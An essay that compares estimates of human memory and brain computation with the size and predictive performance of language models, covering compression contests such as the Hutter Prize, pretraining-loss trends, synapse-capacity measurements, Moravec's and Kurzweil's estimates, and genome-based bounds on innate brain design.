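Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, had already proposed compression as a replacement for Turing's imitation game. Suppose a machine could calculate the probability P of any string of text that a person might write. Given a question q, it could then work out how likely a person would be to give each answer a:

P(a|q) = P(qa) / P(q)

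Here qa is the question followed by the answer. A machine that picks its answers with these probabilities answers just as a person would, so a judge could not tell the two apart. The game is even easier for the machine with real judges, because they expect people to differ from one another.

One objection to measuring intelligence by compression is that people are intelligent but can't compress files. Mahoney replied that people can do the hard part, which is recognising that "roses are red" is more likely than "roses are rod". They fail at the easy part, reproducing exactly the same probabilities during decompression, because their judgments vary from one moment to the next.

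In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter made a more general argument, proving that the best strategy for an agent in an unknown but computable world is to assume that the shortest program consistent with its observations so far controls that world. Finding that program is a compression problem that no algorithm can solve in general, so the proof supports the link between compression and intelligence but does not show how to build such an agent.

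Hutter began funding a prize in 2006 for compressing the first 100 megabytes of a copy of English Wikipedia. In 2020 he raised the nominal fund from €50,000 to €500,000 and switched to the first gigabyte, which Mahoney's benchmark had used from the start. Mahoney chose a gigabyte because it is about as much language as a person processes in a lifetime, at several hours a day, and because at 1 bit per character it compresses to 10⁹ bits, the figure that Turing and Landauer had both reached. He also feared that with much more text, a program could succeed by counting how often phrases occur instead of learning rules.

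The lifetime figure is rough. A gigabyte spread over 70 years is about 6,500 words a day, which takes less than 45 minutes to say aloud, so several hours of speech a day would come to several gigabytes. A 2021 notice on Slashdot equated a lifetime's reading with only 100 megabytes. People have therefore used what one person can take in to justify both contest files, though one is ten times the size of the other.

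The table shows the records listed in the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*. Sizes include the decompressor.

| File | Best before the prize | Latest listed winner | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes | 18.3 megabytes (2006) | 15.3 megabytes (2017) | 1.47 → 1.22 |
| 1 gigabyte | 116.7 megabytes (2019) | 110.8 megabytes (2024) | 0.93 → 0.89 |

*fx2-cmix*, the 2024 winner, needs fewer bits per character than Mahoney's estimate for ordinary English, but it can't answer questions. This isn't quite a refutation, because the file is full of formatting code that is easier to compress than prose, and Mahoney noted that nobody had measured how well people predict it. Still, the improvements don't look much like steps towards understanding. The main changes listed for *fx2-cmix* include a better order for the articles and some language processing.

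### Why large models could not compete

The prize counts the size of the decompressor because an entrant could otherwise hide the whole text inside it. Large language models can't win under this rule, because even one with half a billion parameters takes up 250 megabytes at 4 bits per parameter, more than twice the record for the compressed file and program together. *cmix-obias*, a 2026 submission, does include a component trained in advance, but its parameters take up only 23,002 bytes.

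A larger model improves total compression only if there is enough text for the savings to exceed its extra size. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* gives the example of a model that is one terabyte larger than another and saves 0.01 bits on each byte of text. The savings would equal the extra terabyte after about 800 terabytes of text, or 800,000 times the size of the contest file.

A compressor can use a neural network without storing its parameters in the compressed file. The network starts almost untrained, predicts each piece of text, and then learns from it before predicting the next. The decompressor recreates the parameters by repeating the same training as it recovers the text. But this makes decompression as slow as training, and the prize limits programs to about 50 hours and 10 gigabytes of memory, with no graphics processors.

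Mahoney's benchmark has no such limits. *tufazip* (He, 2026) reduced the same gigabyte to 105.4 megabytes with a 163-million-parameter network that learns as it goes, starting from a smaller trained network compressed to 4.3 megabytes. It ranked second on submission in September 2026. Downing (2026) reports in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* that tufazip needs two Nvidia B200 processors for about a week, and that a dozen programs that combine neural networks with other methods can do better. Despite the extra computation, tufazip's result is only 5 percent smaller than the 2024 prize winner's.

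In effect, both contests reward sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data. Language models instead became capable by training on far more data. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, about 60,000 times as much text as the contest file. Mahoney correctly bet that programs would learn language from raw text and, citing Cyc, that hand-coding would fail, but he was wrong to expect that a gigabyte would be the right amount of text. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* concludes that the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years.

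### Language models as compressors

In 2023, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested large models as compressors, without the prize's limits. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, reduced the gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3 percent of its size, or 0.66 bits per character. The common program gzip reduced it to 32 percent. Including Chinchilla's parameters, at 16 bits each, adds 140 gigabytes and makes the total about 140 times the size of the original file.

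Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so some of this success may come from memorization. Memorization doesn't explain its results on other kinds of data. Although Chinchilla was trained mostly on text, it compressed small pieces of photographs to less than half their size, better than the image format PNG did. The model evidently picked up patterns from the part of the data it had already processed.

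In 2024 researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Tencent tested whether models that compress text better also score higher on tests of ability. They measured how many bits per character about 30 public models needed to encode web text, computer code and mathematics papers, and compared this with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks. The relation was nearly linear, with a correlation of about −0.95, and it held for models from different developers. So prediction tracks what models can do, at least among models trained in similar ways. But the line had to be fitted to existing models, and it doesn't show how few bits per character a machine would need to be as capable as a person.

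### Better than people, but not as capable

The Hutter Prize's question-and-answer page, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, says most people would agree that exceeding human performance at this task constitutes artificial general intelligence.

In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared how well people and language models predict the next token of web pages. People's first guess was right about 30 percent of the time. Even Ada, the smallest GPT-3 model OpenAI offered, did better, and a second experiment that measured probabilities gave the same result. Ada was far from generally intelligent, since even the full-sized GPT-3 got most five-digit sums wrong.

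One explanation is that reasoning has very little effect on the average score. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on a step of reasoning, and that a model capable of that step raises the probability of the right token from 1/8 to nearly 1. This saves about 3 bits per thousand tokens. At 0.7 bits per character and four characters per token, a thousand tokens take about 2,800 bits to encode, so reasoning improves the score by about a tenth of a percent. A model can gain more than that by learning how often each writer uses a comma. People are poor at estimating such frequencies, so a machine can beat them on average while being much worse at the few predictions that require reasoning.

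Mahoney's proof still holds, because it assumes a machine that gives the right probability for every string, including the answers to hard questions. But it doesn't extend from perfect prediction to prediction that is human-level on average. Mahoney was more careful than the prize's organisers. He wrote that a program that matched people would solve the problem of building a language model, but that making it useful for a particular purpose was a different problem.

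### The pretraining-loss record

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist returned to the idea that prediction measures intelligence. Pachocki (2026) describes modern AI as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. He also reports how well OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, after pretraining alone, predicted OpenAI's own code, which they had not seen.

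The measure is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. To calculate it, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, we take the probability that the model gave to each correct token, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results. Dividing by 0.693 converts the loss to bits per token. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives these values:

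| Model | Loss | Bits per token | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 1.43 | 37 percent |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 1.31 | 40 percent |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 1.10 | 47 percent |

The last column, the geometric mean, rises by ten points. That seems small compared with the difference in ability between GPT-3.5 and a model that solves famous open problems, which is consistent with the average giving little weight to the hardest predictions.

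METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data for 13 models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and one year at the later rate.

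It is unclear how much of this is a lasting acceleration. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, helped by unused computing power. If so, the steep line is partly a return to the older trend. The mathematician and philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the graph's shape is an artefact of the measurement, though *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) doubts this.

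Mowshowitz notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more capable. Nearly all of that progress came from training after pretraining, in which models learn to reason at length. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149.

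In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal loss, scores on Epoch AI's index of capabilities rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress came without any improvement in predicting text. The result was much the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text, but it may not hold for closed models.

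The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when loss fell sharply without a corresponding change in the broad capability indexes. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, who published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to Pachocki, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks it has drawbacks as a basis for safety limits, partly because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training by reward.

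The larger difficulty for forecasting is knowing which capabilities a model will have at a given loss. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Pachocki now expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but his forecast does not specify which ones. At METR's rate for 2026, a model would get from 0.76 to that range in five or six months.

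## Counting synapses

OpenAI's measurements show how well a model predicts text, but they don't show how large a machine has to be to match a person. Many researchers have tried to get the size from the brain instead. They can count its parts without settling what a person knows, and the arithmetic is short. If the brain keeps its memories in its synapses, then

storage = number of synapses × bits per synapse

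and if each signal that crosses a synapse counts as one operation, then

operations per second = number of synapses × signals per synapse per second

The first formula gave the earlier figure of 5 × 10¹⁴ bits for the brain's raw capacity. The second formula gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second for 10¹⁴ synapses that each pass on between 1 and 100 signals a second.

These calculations depend on uncertain synapse counts. Merkle found estimates ranging from 10¹³ to 10¹⁵. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good wrote that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has about five billion neurons with thousands of synapses each, but he mentioned that another researcher had suggested 300,000 each. The total is 1.5 × 10¹³ synapses at 3,000 per neuron and a hundred times that at 300,000.

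Good also cited an estimate that whales have about three times as many neurons as people, and wondered whether some whales might be ultraintelligent. If they aren't, intelligence must depend on more than the number of neurons. He did not convert his synapse counts into bits. His one clear figure for memory was an upper limit of ten million statements learned in a lifetime, which is 6 × 10⁸ bits at the 60 bits per statement used above for Cyc. He thought a machine of his day could easily store that much, and that the hard part was finding the right item quickly.

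### Von Neumann's lifetime of impulses

Von Neumann's famous 10²⁰ bits did not come from synapses. In the 1950s he assumed that a nerve cell takes in about 14 distinct impressions a second, each worth one bit. He treated all 10¹⁰ nerve cells, by his count, as receivers of this kind and added up 60 years of impressions:

14 bits × 10¹⁰ cells × 2 × 10⁹ seconds = 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits

He assumed that the brain keeps every impulse, and he also had to count each one as new information. But a person who stares at a wall for a minute receives nearly the same signals over and over.

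The same method gives absurd results for a computer. A phone's processor has roughly 10¹⁰ transistors, which can switch about 10⁹ times a second. Over three years, or 10⁸ seconds, that allows up to 10²⁷ switching events, while the phone stores about 10¹² bits. Von Neumann's figure likewise measures the information passing through the brain rather than the amount it stores. If the brain stored 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits in 10¹⁴ synapses, each synapse would have to hold 2.8 million bits.

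Von Neumann admitted that he did not know where the brain keeps its memories. He compared this ignorance to that of the Greeks, who suspected that the mind was in the diaphragm.

### What one synapse can hold

Later researchers could measure synapses directly. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (2015), Bartol, Bromer and colleagues studied the rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories. Many synapses there sit on spines, small knobs on the receiving branches of a nerve cell. The larger the spine's head, the stronger the synapse. The researchers used electron-microscope images to reconstruct a block of tissue about 6 micrometres across that contained 287 complete spines. The largest heads had 60 times the volume of the smallest.

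This range can hold a lot of information only if the brain sets each size precisely. One way to test the precision is to compare the sizes of two synapses that have had exactly the same history of signals. The tissue contained such pairs, because a single incoming fibre sometimes makes two contacts with the same branch. In 17 of these pairs, seven of them from two other animals, the sizes typically varied by only about 8 percent. Contacts that one fibre made with different branches, which had different histories, matched no better than spines chosen at random.

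At that precision, 26 distinguishable sizes fit into the 60-fold range, each about 17 percent larger than the one before. This gives a capacity of log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits. Neighbouring sizes count as distinguishable if an ideal observer could tell them apart 69 percent of the time. Raising that standard to 76 percent reduces the number of sizes to 23 and the capacity to 4.5 bits.

The result relies on few pairs, and a synapse carries the full 4.7 bits only if all 26 sizes are equally common, whereas small spines far outnumbered large ones in the tissue. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, a later analysis of several mammalian brains, reports 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine, or 4 to 10 distinguishable states. For spine volume in the rat hippocampus, it gives 2.7 to 2.8 bits and attributes the difference from the earlier figure to the estimation method.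 It also estimates that the cortex can hold 1 to 1.5 × 10¹² bits per cubic centimetre. A human cortex is roughly 500 cubic centimetres, so it could hold 5 to 7.5 × 10¹⁴ bits.

These figures describe what someone could read by measuring every spine. A brain can only recover a memory through the firing of its cells, so *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* treats the number of possible states as an upper bound.

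In mathematical models of such networks, the usable storage is about 1 bit per synapse. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) shows how the same storage can support two kinds of memory. A network of 1,000 neurons with a million connections can either recall about 1,000 patterns of 1,000 bits each or recognise about a million patterns, since recording that it has seen a pattern before takes only one bit. Both come to about a million bits. This may help explain why people can recognise thousands of pictures that they could not draw from memory.

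The Future of Humanity Institute's survey includes a still lower figure, 0.25 bits per synapse, from models of the large Purkinje cells in the cerebellum, a brain region that helps control movement. But the brain may also store information in which cells are connected. The earlier figure of 33 bits per synapse for this information assumes that a neuron can connect to any other neuron in the brain. A branch can reach only nearby neurons, however, and geometrical arguments cited in the survey give 3 to 5 bits.

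At the lowest of these figures, 10¹⁴ synapses would hold 2.5 × 10¹³ bits. At 4.7 bits for strength plus 5 for location, they would hold almost 10¹⁵. The number of synapses is therefore about as uncertain as the amount of information each one stores.

### Moravec and the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec used synapses to estimate the brain's storage but not its computing power. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, looked for a piece of nervous tissue whose job engineers already knew how to program, and chose the retina. Besides sensing light, it detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot-vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection:

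1,000,000 points × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

Moravec expressed this as 1,000 MIPS, or million instructions per second. He put the brain at 100,000 times the size of the retina, which gives

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 10⁸ MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second

For storage, he supposed that each synapse holds about a byte:

10¹⁴ synapses × 1 byte = 10¹⁴ bytes, or 10⁸ megabytes

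That is 8 × 10¹⁴ bits. The memory and speed estimates work out to one megabyte per MIPS, roughly the ratio computers have had since the 1940s, and Moravec saw this as a sign that the estimates agreed. The byte per synapse was a guess, but it was within a factor of two of Bartol and colleagues' later figure of 4.7 bits.

An estimate that starts from the retina doesn't require knowing how the retina's cells work. One critic thought that tiny protein tubes inside neurons might also compute, which would raise the estimate at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that his comparison already includes anything these tubes contribute to what the retina does.

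Scaling up from the retina to the brain is much harder to justify. Moravec himself called it a "risky extrapolation" in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000). His factor of 100,000 looks too large. He described the retina as under a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which gives a volume of up to 0.05 cubic centimetres. A brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is 30,000 times that size. A whole human retina covers about 11 square centimetres, which reduces the ratio to a few thousand.

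The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote the Future of Humanity Institute's survey, criticised the scaling in the published comments on Moravec's paper (*Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, 1998), to which the economist Robin Hanson also contributed. Sandberg argued that the retina is a flat, highly optimised structure that repeats the same circuit, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do much more computing. He also preferred to compare numbers of neurons. The brain has 10¹¹ to 10¹² neurons, only 1,000 to 10,000 times the retina's 10⁸. Sandberg wrote that Moravec's figure might therefore be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but this must be a slip, because a smaller ratio makes the figure too large.

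Sandberg then made his own estimate, which was a hundred times Moravec's. He divided the cortex into about 10⁸ columns of 100 neurons each and assumed that each column connects to 1 percent of the others, which makes 10¹⁴ links. At 100 signals a second per link and one instruction per signal, the cortex would need 10¹⁶ instructions a second.

Moravec answered that volume is a better guide than the number of neurons, since evolution can use the same resources for either two small neurons or one large one. He also rejected counting signals, because a brain may need many of them to get a result that a computer could reach in a few steps. He wrote that the final computation matters, "not the fuss in doing it." That is a good reason to start from function, but it doesn't make the retina representative of the brain.

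### Kurzweil's figures and the 2008 roadmap

The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended Moravec's approach to other parts of the brain in 2005. One research group estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10¹¹ calculations a second. The brain uses at least 0.1 percent of its neurons for this, so the whole brain would need about 10¹⁴. A simulation of 10⁴ neurons in the cerebellum took 10⁸ calculations a second, or 10⁴ per neuron, which gives 10¹⁵ for a brain of 10¹¹ neurons. Kurzweil adopted 10¹⁶ to be cautious. He allowed 10¹⁹ for copying a particular person's mind, which might require simulating each connection in detail.

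His estimate of human memory started with expertise. He assumed that an expert knows about 100,000 "chunks", such as the board positions a chess master recognises, and that these make up 1 percent of everything the expert knows. He allowed a million bits per chunk, based on his experience of building pattern-recognition systems:

100,000 chunks × 100 × 10⁶ bits = 10¹³ bits

A million bits per chunk is a very high estimate. A chess position has 64 squares, each empty or holding one of 12 kinds of piece, so storing it takes at most 64 × log₂ 13 = 237 bits. If every chunk were that small, the total would be 2.4 × 10⁹ bits, close to Landauer's result. A face that someone can recognise from any angle must take more, but nobody has measured how much more. Kurzweil also estimated the total from the brain's wiring. At 10⁴ bits for each of 10¹⁴ connections, he got 10¹⁸ bits, five orders of magnitude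 more than his estimate from chunks.

Sandberg and Bostrom made their 2008 survey for a project that needs even more detail. In whole brain emulation, engineers would scan a brain and run a copy of it on a computer, perhaps without understanding how it thinks. The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap gives these requirements for a human brain, with storage converted here to bits:

| What the computer simulates | Storage (bits) | Computation (FLOP/s) |
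|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Each neuron's signals | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 8 × 10¹⁶ | 10²² |
| Chemical processes in each neuron | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 10²⁵ |
| Individual molecules | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 10⁴³ |

The range is huge because nobody knew how much detail a working copy needs. These are requirements for imitating a brain's physical activity, and a machine that reached the same answers by another method could need far less. The survey's list of other people's estimates also contains an arithmetic error. It gives one estimate as 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits, but the assumptions beside it (10¹⁵ compartments with 14 bytes each) give 1.12 × 10¹⁷. After correcting this, eleven of the twelve memory estimates fall between 10⁹ and 10²⁰ bits.

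### Hanson's question about knowledge

Moravec thought his estimate explained why AI had progressed so slowly. According to *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), the computers that AI researchers used stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, a hundred-millionth of what he thought the brain could do. Computing became much cheaper, but the researchers' budgets fell just as fast, and they went from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Once the machines got faster in the 1990s, programs began to read printed text and recognise speech.

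Hanson first asked whose computer determines the rate of progress. He argued that if it were the typical researcher's, a funder could speed up progress by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec responded with a simple model in which 1,000 researchers start with 100 MIPS each, and computing power per dollar doubles every year. Each researcher has 10⁸ MIPS after 20 years. If the funder keeps only ten researchers and gives each a $10 million computer, they reach that level in 14 years. But Moravec doubted that ten people could try enough ideas in that time. Hanson replied that a full model would have to include how many trials the work takes and how that number depends on the researchers and their machines.

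His other, more fundamental objection was that Moravec's examples of progress came from fields such as chess, vision and speech, which many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed to need too much computing power. These researchers had chosen problems where they thought the main obstacle was their programs' lack of knowledge, and he questioned whether faster computers would help with that.

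Moravec answered that the pioneers of symbolic AI had made a giant mistake by copying only the conscious surface of thought. Most intelligence is unconscious, he wrote, and "requires Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge." A teraop is a trillion operations per second. Hanson then asked whether researchers would gather that knowledge as fast as hardware improved. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly got vast amounts of computing power, but maintained that computing power was the main constraint at the time.

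Moravec's original paper contained a better answer. He noticed that as programs grew from a few hundred thousand bytes to tens of millions, people stopped writing most of the content by hand and the programs learned it from examples. He expected big computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, to process large training sets and distil the results into programs that manufacturers would copy into huge numbers of robots. Faster computers therefore help to supply knowledge if machines learn it.

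Language models work in much this way, although they learned to write long before robots could do housework. DeepSeek-V4-Pro learned from 33 trillion tokens, or about 130 terabytes of text. At two FLOP per active parameter, it needs about 5 teraops (5 × 10¹² FLOP/s) to write 50 tokens a second. But Moravec greatly underestimated the difference between training and use. If training took 100 days, it required about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 200,000 times as much as running one copy.

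Hanson was right that hardware alone would not supply knowledge. The text also had to exist in digital form, and researchers needed a method that could learn from it. The outcome still favours Moravec on the main point, because no one found a way to acquire that much knowledge without much computation.

### McCarthy's view that computers were fast enough

John McCarthy, one of the pioneers Moravec was criticising, held the opposite view for decades. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them." He argued that whenever a program needs a lot of computation to match a person, its designers do not understand how to do the task efficiently.

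Chess offers some support for this. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 while examining about 200 million positions a second. Moravec rated its chess hardware at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He took this as support for the estimate by assuming that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, a fraction nobody had measured. In 2009 a program called Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament at grandmaster level on a mobile phone, examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second. Deep Blue's speed was therefore a poor measure of what chess requires, and McCarthy had predicted that human-level chess would eventually take far less computation.

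His prediction about general intelligence has less support. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of 1977, had at most 8 megabytes of main memory, or 6.7 × 10⁷ bits. The half-billion-parameter model that matches GPT-3's exam score needs more than 100 times as much memory at 16 bits per parameter. McCarthy's claim could still be true, since someone may yet find a much smaller program with general ability. But it was a poor guide to research, because language models improved largely through more computation, and the kind of understanding he hoped for has still not produced a comparable program.

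### Is a parameter like a synapse?

People often compare model parameters to synapses because both set the strength of a connection and change through learning. They also have similar capacities. A parameter seems to retain 2 to 3.6 bits of knowledge, and most estimates for the strength of a synapse are between 1 and 4.7 bits. Both hold less usable information than a physical description suggests.

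The brain is still larger by this comparison. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about one for every 36 synapses in the brain, and GPT-3 had one for every 570. But parameter counts and synapse counts do not measure quite the same thing.

A count of synapses includes many copies of similar circuits, which a computer needs to store only once. A retina, for example, needs a separate circuit at each of the million points where it detects edges and motion. Moravec's vision program could store one procedure of about 100 instructions and apply it to every point. A language model likewise applies the same parameters to every token in a text.

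Synapses are also much less reliable than parameters, which have the same value every time the computer uses them. A signal often arrives at a synapse without releasing any of the chemical that would pass it on. Bartol and colleagues calculated that if only one signal in ten succeeds, a synapse must average about 1,300 signals to reach the precision they observed, which takes 22 minutes at one signal a second. In 1965, Good suggested that a machine with reliable parts might need far fewer operations than the brain.

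Other differences make a synapse more capable than a parameter. A synapse's strength can rise or fall within a second depending on how often signals have just arrived, and it keeps changing throughout life. The brain can also grow a connection between two cells that had none, whereas training usually adjusts only the strengths of connections that developers have already laid out.

### The brain's language areas

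It may seem fairer to compare a language model with only the brain areas that respond mainly to language. These lie mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes and occupy a few percent of the cortex. If they contain 3 percent of 10¹⁴ synapses, they have 3 trillion, almost the same as Kimi K3's parameter count.

The match is probably a coincidence. People who have lost nearly all their language after a stroke can often still do arithmetic and play chess, so the brain's language areas can't be responsible for most reasoning. Models do mathematics, write programs and answer questions about the physical world, and people use much more of the brain to do these things. The language areas are therefore too small a part of the brain to compare with a model.

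The whole brain probably has too many synapses for a fair comparison, since much of it controls movement or processes the senses. The cerebellum contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, yet a few people born without one have learned to walk and talk, though late and with difficulty. Some children who lose half of their cortex to surgery also grow up able to speak and go to school. A fair count must lie between 3 × 10¹² and 10¹⁴ synapses, but no experiment has established a single value.

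### Where the models fall

The table puts the estimates in order and adds the storage that several models need.

| Estimate or model | Bits |
|---|---|
| Landauer's functional memory | 10⁹ |
| Half-billion-parameter model, 16 bits each | 8 × 10⁹ |
| GPT-3, 16 bits per parameter | 2.8 × 10¹² |
| Knowledge that DeepSeek-V4-Pro could store | 3 to 6 × 10¹² |
| Kurzweil, from chunks of knowledge | 10¹³ |
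| Kimi K3, 4 bits per parameter | 1.1 × 10¹³ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 16 bits per parameter | 2.6 × 10¹³ |
| 10¹⁴ synapses at 1 bit | 10¹⁴ |
| 10¹⁴ synapses at 4.7 bits | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Moravec, 1 byte per synapse | 8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil, from the brain's wiring | 10¹⁸ |
| Von Neumann, from nerve impulses | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |

The largest open models fall between the two main groups of estimates. They take up about 10,000 times as many bits as Landauer measured, and between a quarter and about a seventieth of the estimates based on synapse counts of 10¹⁴ to 8 × 10¹⁴. Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹³ bits is the closest to their size, although he assumed a number of bits per chunk that seems far too high for chess positions. A machine that knew only as many facts as a person might need less storage than these models.

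Moravec's computing estimate looks high by a similar factor. Kimi K3 needs about 10¹³ FLOP/s to write 50 tokens a second, which is a tenth of Moravec's 10¹⁴ instructions per second and a thousandth of Kurzweil's 10¹⁶. That is much faster than anyone can speak. At a normal talking speed of four tokens a second, it would need less than 10¹² FLOP/s. These comparisons favor the model, because a person who is talking also sees, keeps their balance and learns.

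## Counting the information in the genome

An adult's synapses reflect both the brain's inborn design and what the person has learned. An engineer who builds a machine that learns, as Turing suggested, has to supply only the inborn part. Several researchers have estimated the size of that part from the genome, which has to contain whatever people inherit through their DNA.

At 2 bits per base, the human genome holds 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes. This is far too little for a list of the brain's connections. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), estimates that the list would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, using 37 bits to name each synapse's target. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Even at 3 bits per synapse, the lowest of the earlier estimates, the list would need 50,000 times the genome's capacity.

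The genome must therefore hold rules for wiring a brain rather than a list of its connections. Zador's simplest example is a grid in which each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours. This rule fits in one sentence however many neurons there are, but a brain wired this way could not do much.

A genome can have enough room to specify every connection in a very small brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table with one bit for every possible connection takes 302², or about 90,000 bits. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that its genome has room for 2 × 10⁸ bits. Moravec (1998) had drawn a similar contrast between insects and people in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*. An insect has about 100,000 neurons and a few hundred million bits of genome, or a few thousand bits per neuron, which is enough to identify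 over a hundred connected neurons at 17 bits each. Moravec concluded that insects are hardwired from birth, while a human brain starts out as regular structures that learning trims.

### Kurzweil's million lines of code

Kurzweil tried to work out how much of the genome matters for the brain. The biologist PZ Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, quotes the steps of his 2010 calculation:

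- The whole genome holds about 800 million bytes (Kurzweil rounded up).
- Compression removes repetition and leaves 50 million bytes.
- About half of that concerns the brain, or 25 million bytes.
- At 25 bytes a line, this equals a million lines of code.

The result is 2 × 10⁸ bits, a fifth of what Landauer thought a person remembers.

The second step is the weakest. Kurzweil's usual example of repetition was Alu, a sequence about 300 bases long. Warren Smith counts over a million copies, but they make up only 11 percent of human DNA, so storing Alu once would save little. The copies have also mutated, and a lossless compressor must record how each one differs. Programs designed for DNA still need roughly 1.6 bits per base, or about 600 megabytes for the whole genome.

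Reducing the genome to 50 megabytes requires discarding DNA that seems to do nothing, in addition to compression. This is reasonable, because the amount of DNA is a poor guide to an animal's complexity. The marbled lungfish has more than 40 times as much as a person. A commenter on the forum post *evolution could encode the brain in dna* estimates that natural selection has preserved about 8.2 percent of human DNA across mammals, or 62 megabytes. Smith counts only about 2 percent as functional, or 12 megabytes. Kurzweil used 23 million bytes in an earlier essay, Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*. His figure of 50 million is therefore plausible.

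### Baum's short program and long search

In *What is Thought?*, the physicist and computer scientist Eric Baum (2004) also thought the inborn design was short, but concluded that it would be very hard to reproduce. He compared the genome to a program's source code and the brain to the running program. According to *Book Review* (Palermo, 2020), Baum put the source code at about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes.

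Smith repeats the derivation with newer numbers. Each gene describes a protein, a chain of about 300 amino acids of 20 kinds:

23,000 genes × 300 amino acids × log₂ 20 = 3 × 10⁷ bits

Doubling this to allow for the DNA that controls when genes are active gives 6 × 10⁷ bits.

Baum then noted that many different proteins can do the same job. In one experiment, about one random protein in 10¹¹ could bind ATP, the molecule that powers cells. If proteins that can do other jobs are equally common, specifying a protein by its job takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, and the total falls to 1.7 million bits. Smith calls this a dramatic extrapolation from one data point.

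Smith went further and assumed that only 2 percent of the design separates people from unintelligent animals, which leaves between 6 and 81 kilobytes by his method of counting. But those kilobytes would be instructions for modifying an ape's brain. Like a software update, they would be useless without the original design.

Baum's main interest was in how evolution found the program. He estimated very roughly that it tried 10³⁵ creatures on the way to human beings. A blind search for a program of n bits may have to test 2ⁿ candidates, and 10³⁵ is about 2¹¹⁶, so such a search could not get much beyond 116 bits. Baum therefore imagined a better method that needs only n⁴ tries:

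(8 × 10⁷)⁴ = 4 × 10³¹

Evolution could have managed that many. The formula is only an illustration, since Baum had no method that achieves it. *Project to Build Programs that Understand* (Baum, 2008) adopts Smith's much higher estimate of 10⁴⁴ creatures, but this would extend a blind search by only 30 bits.

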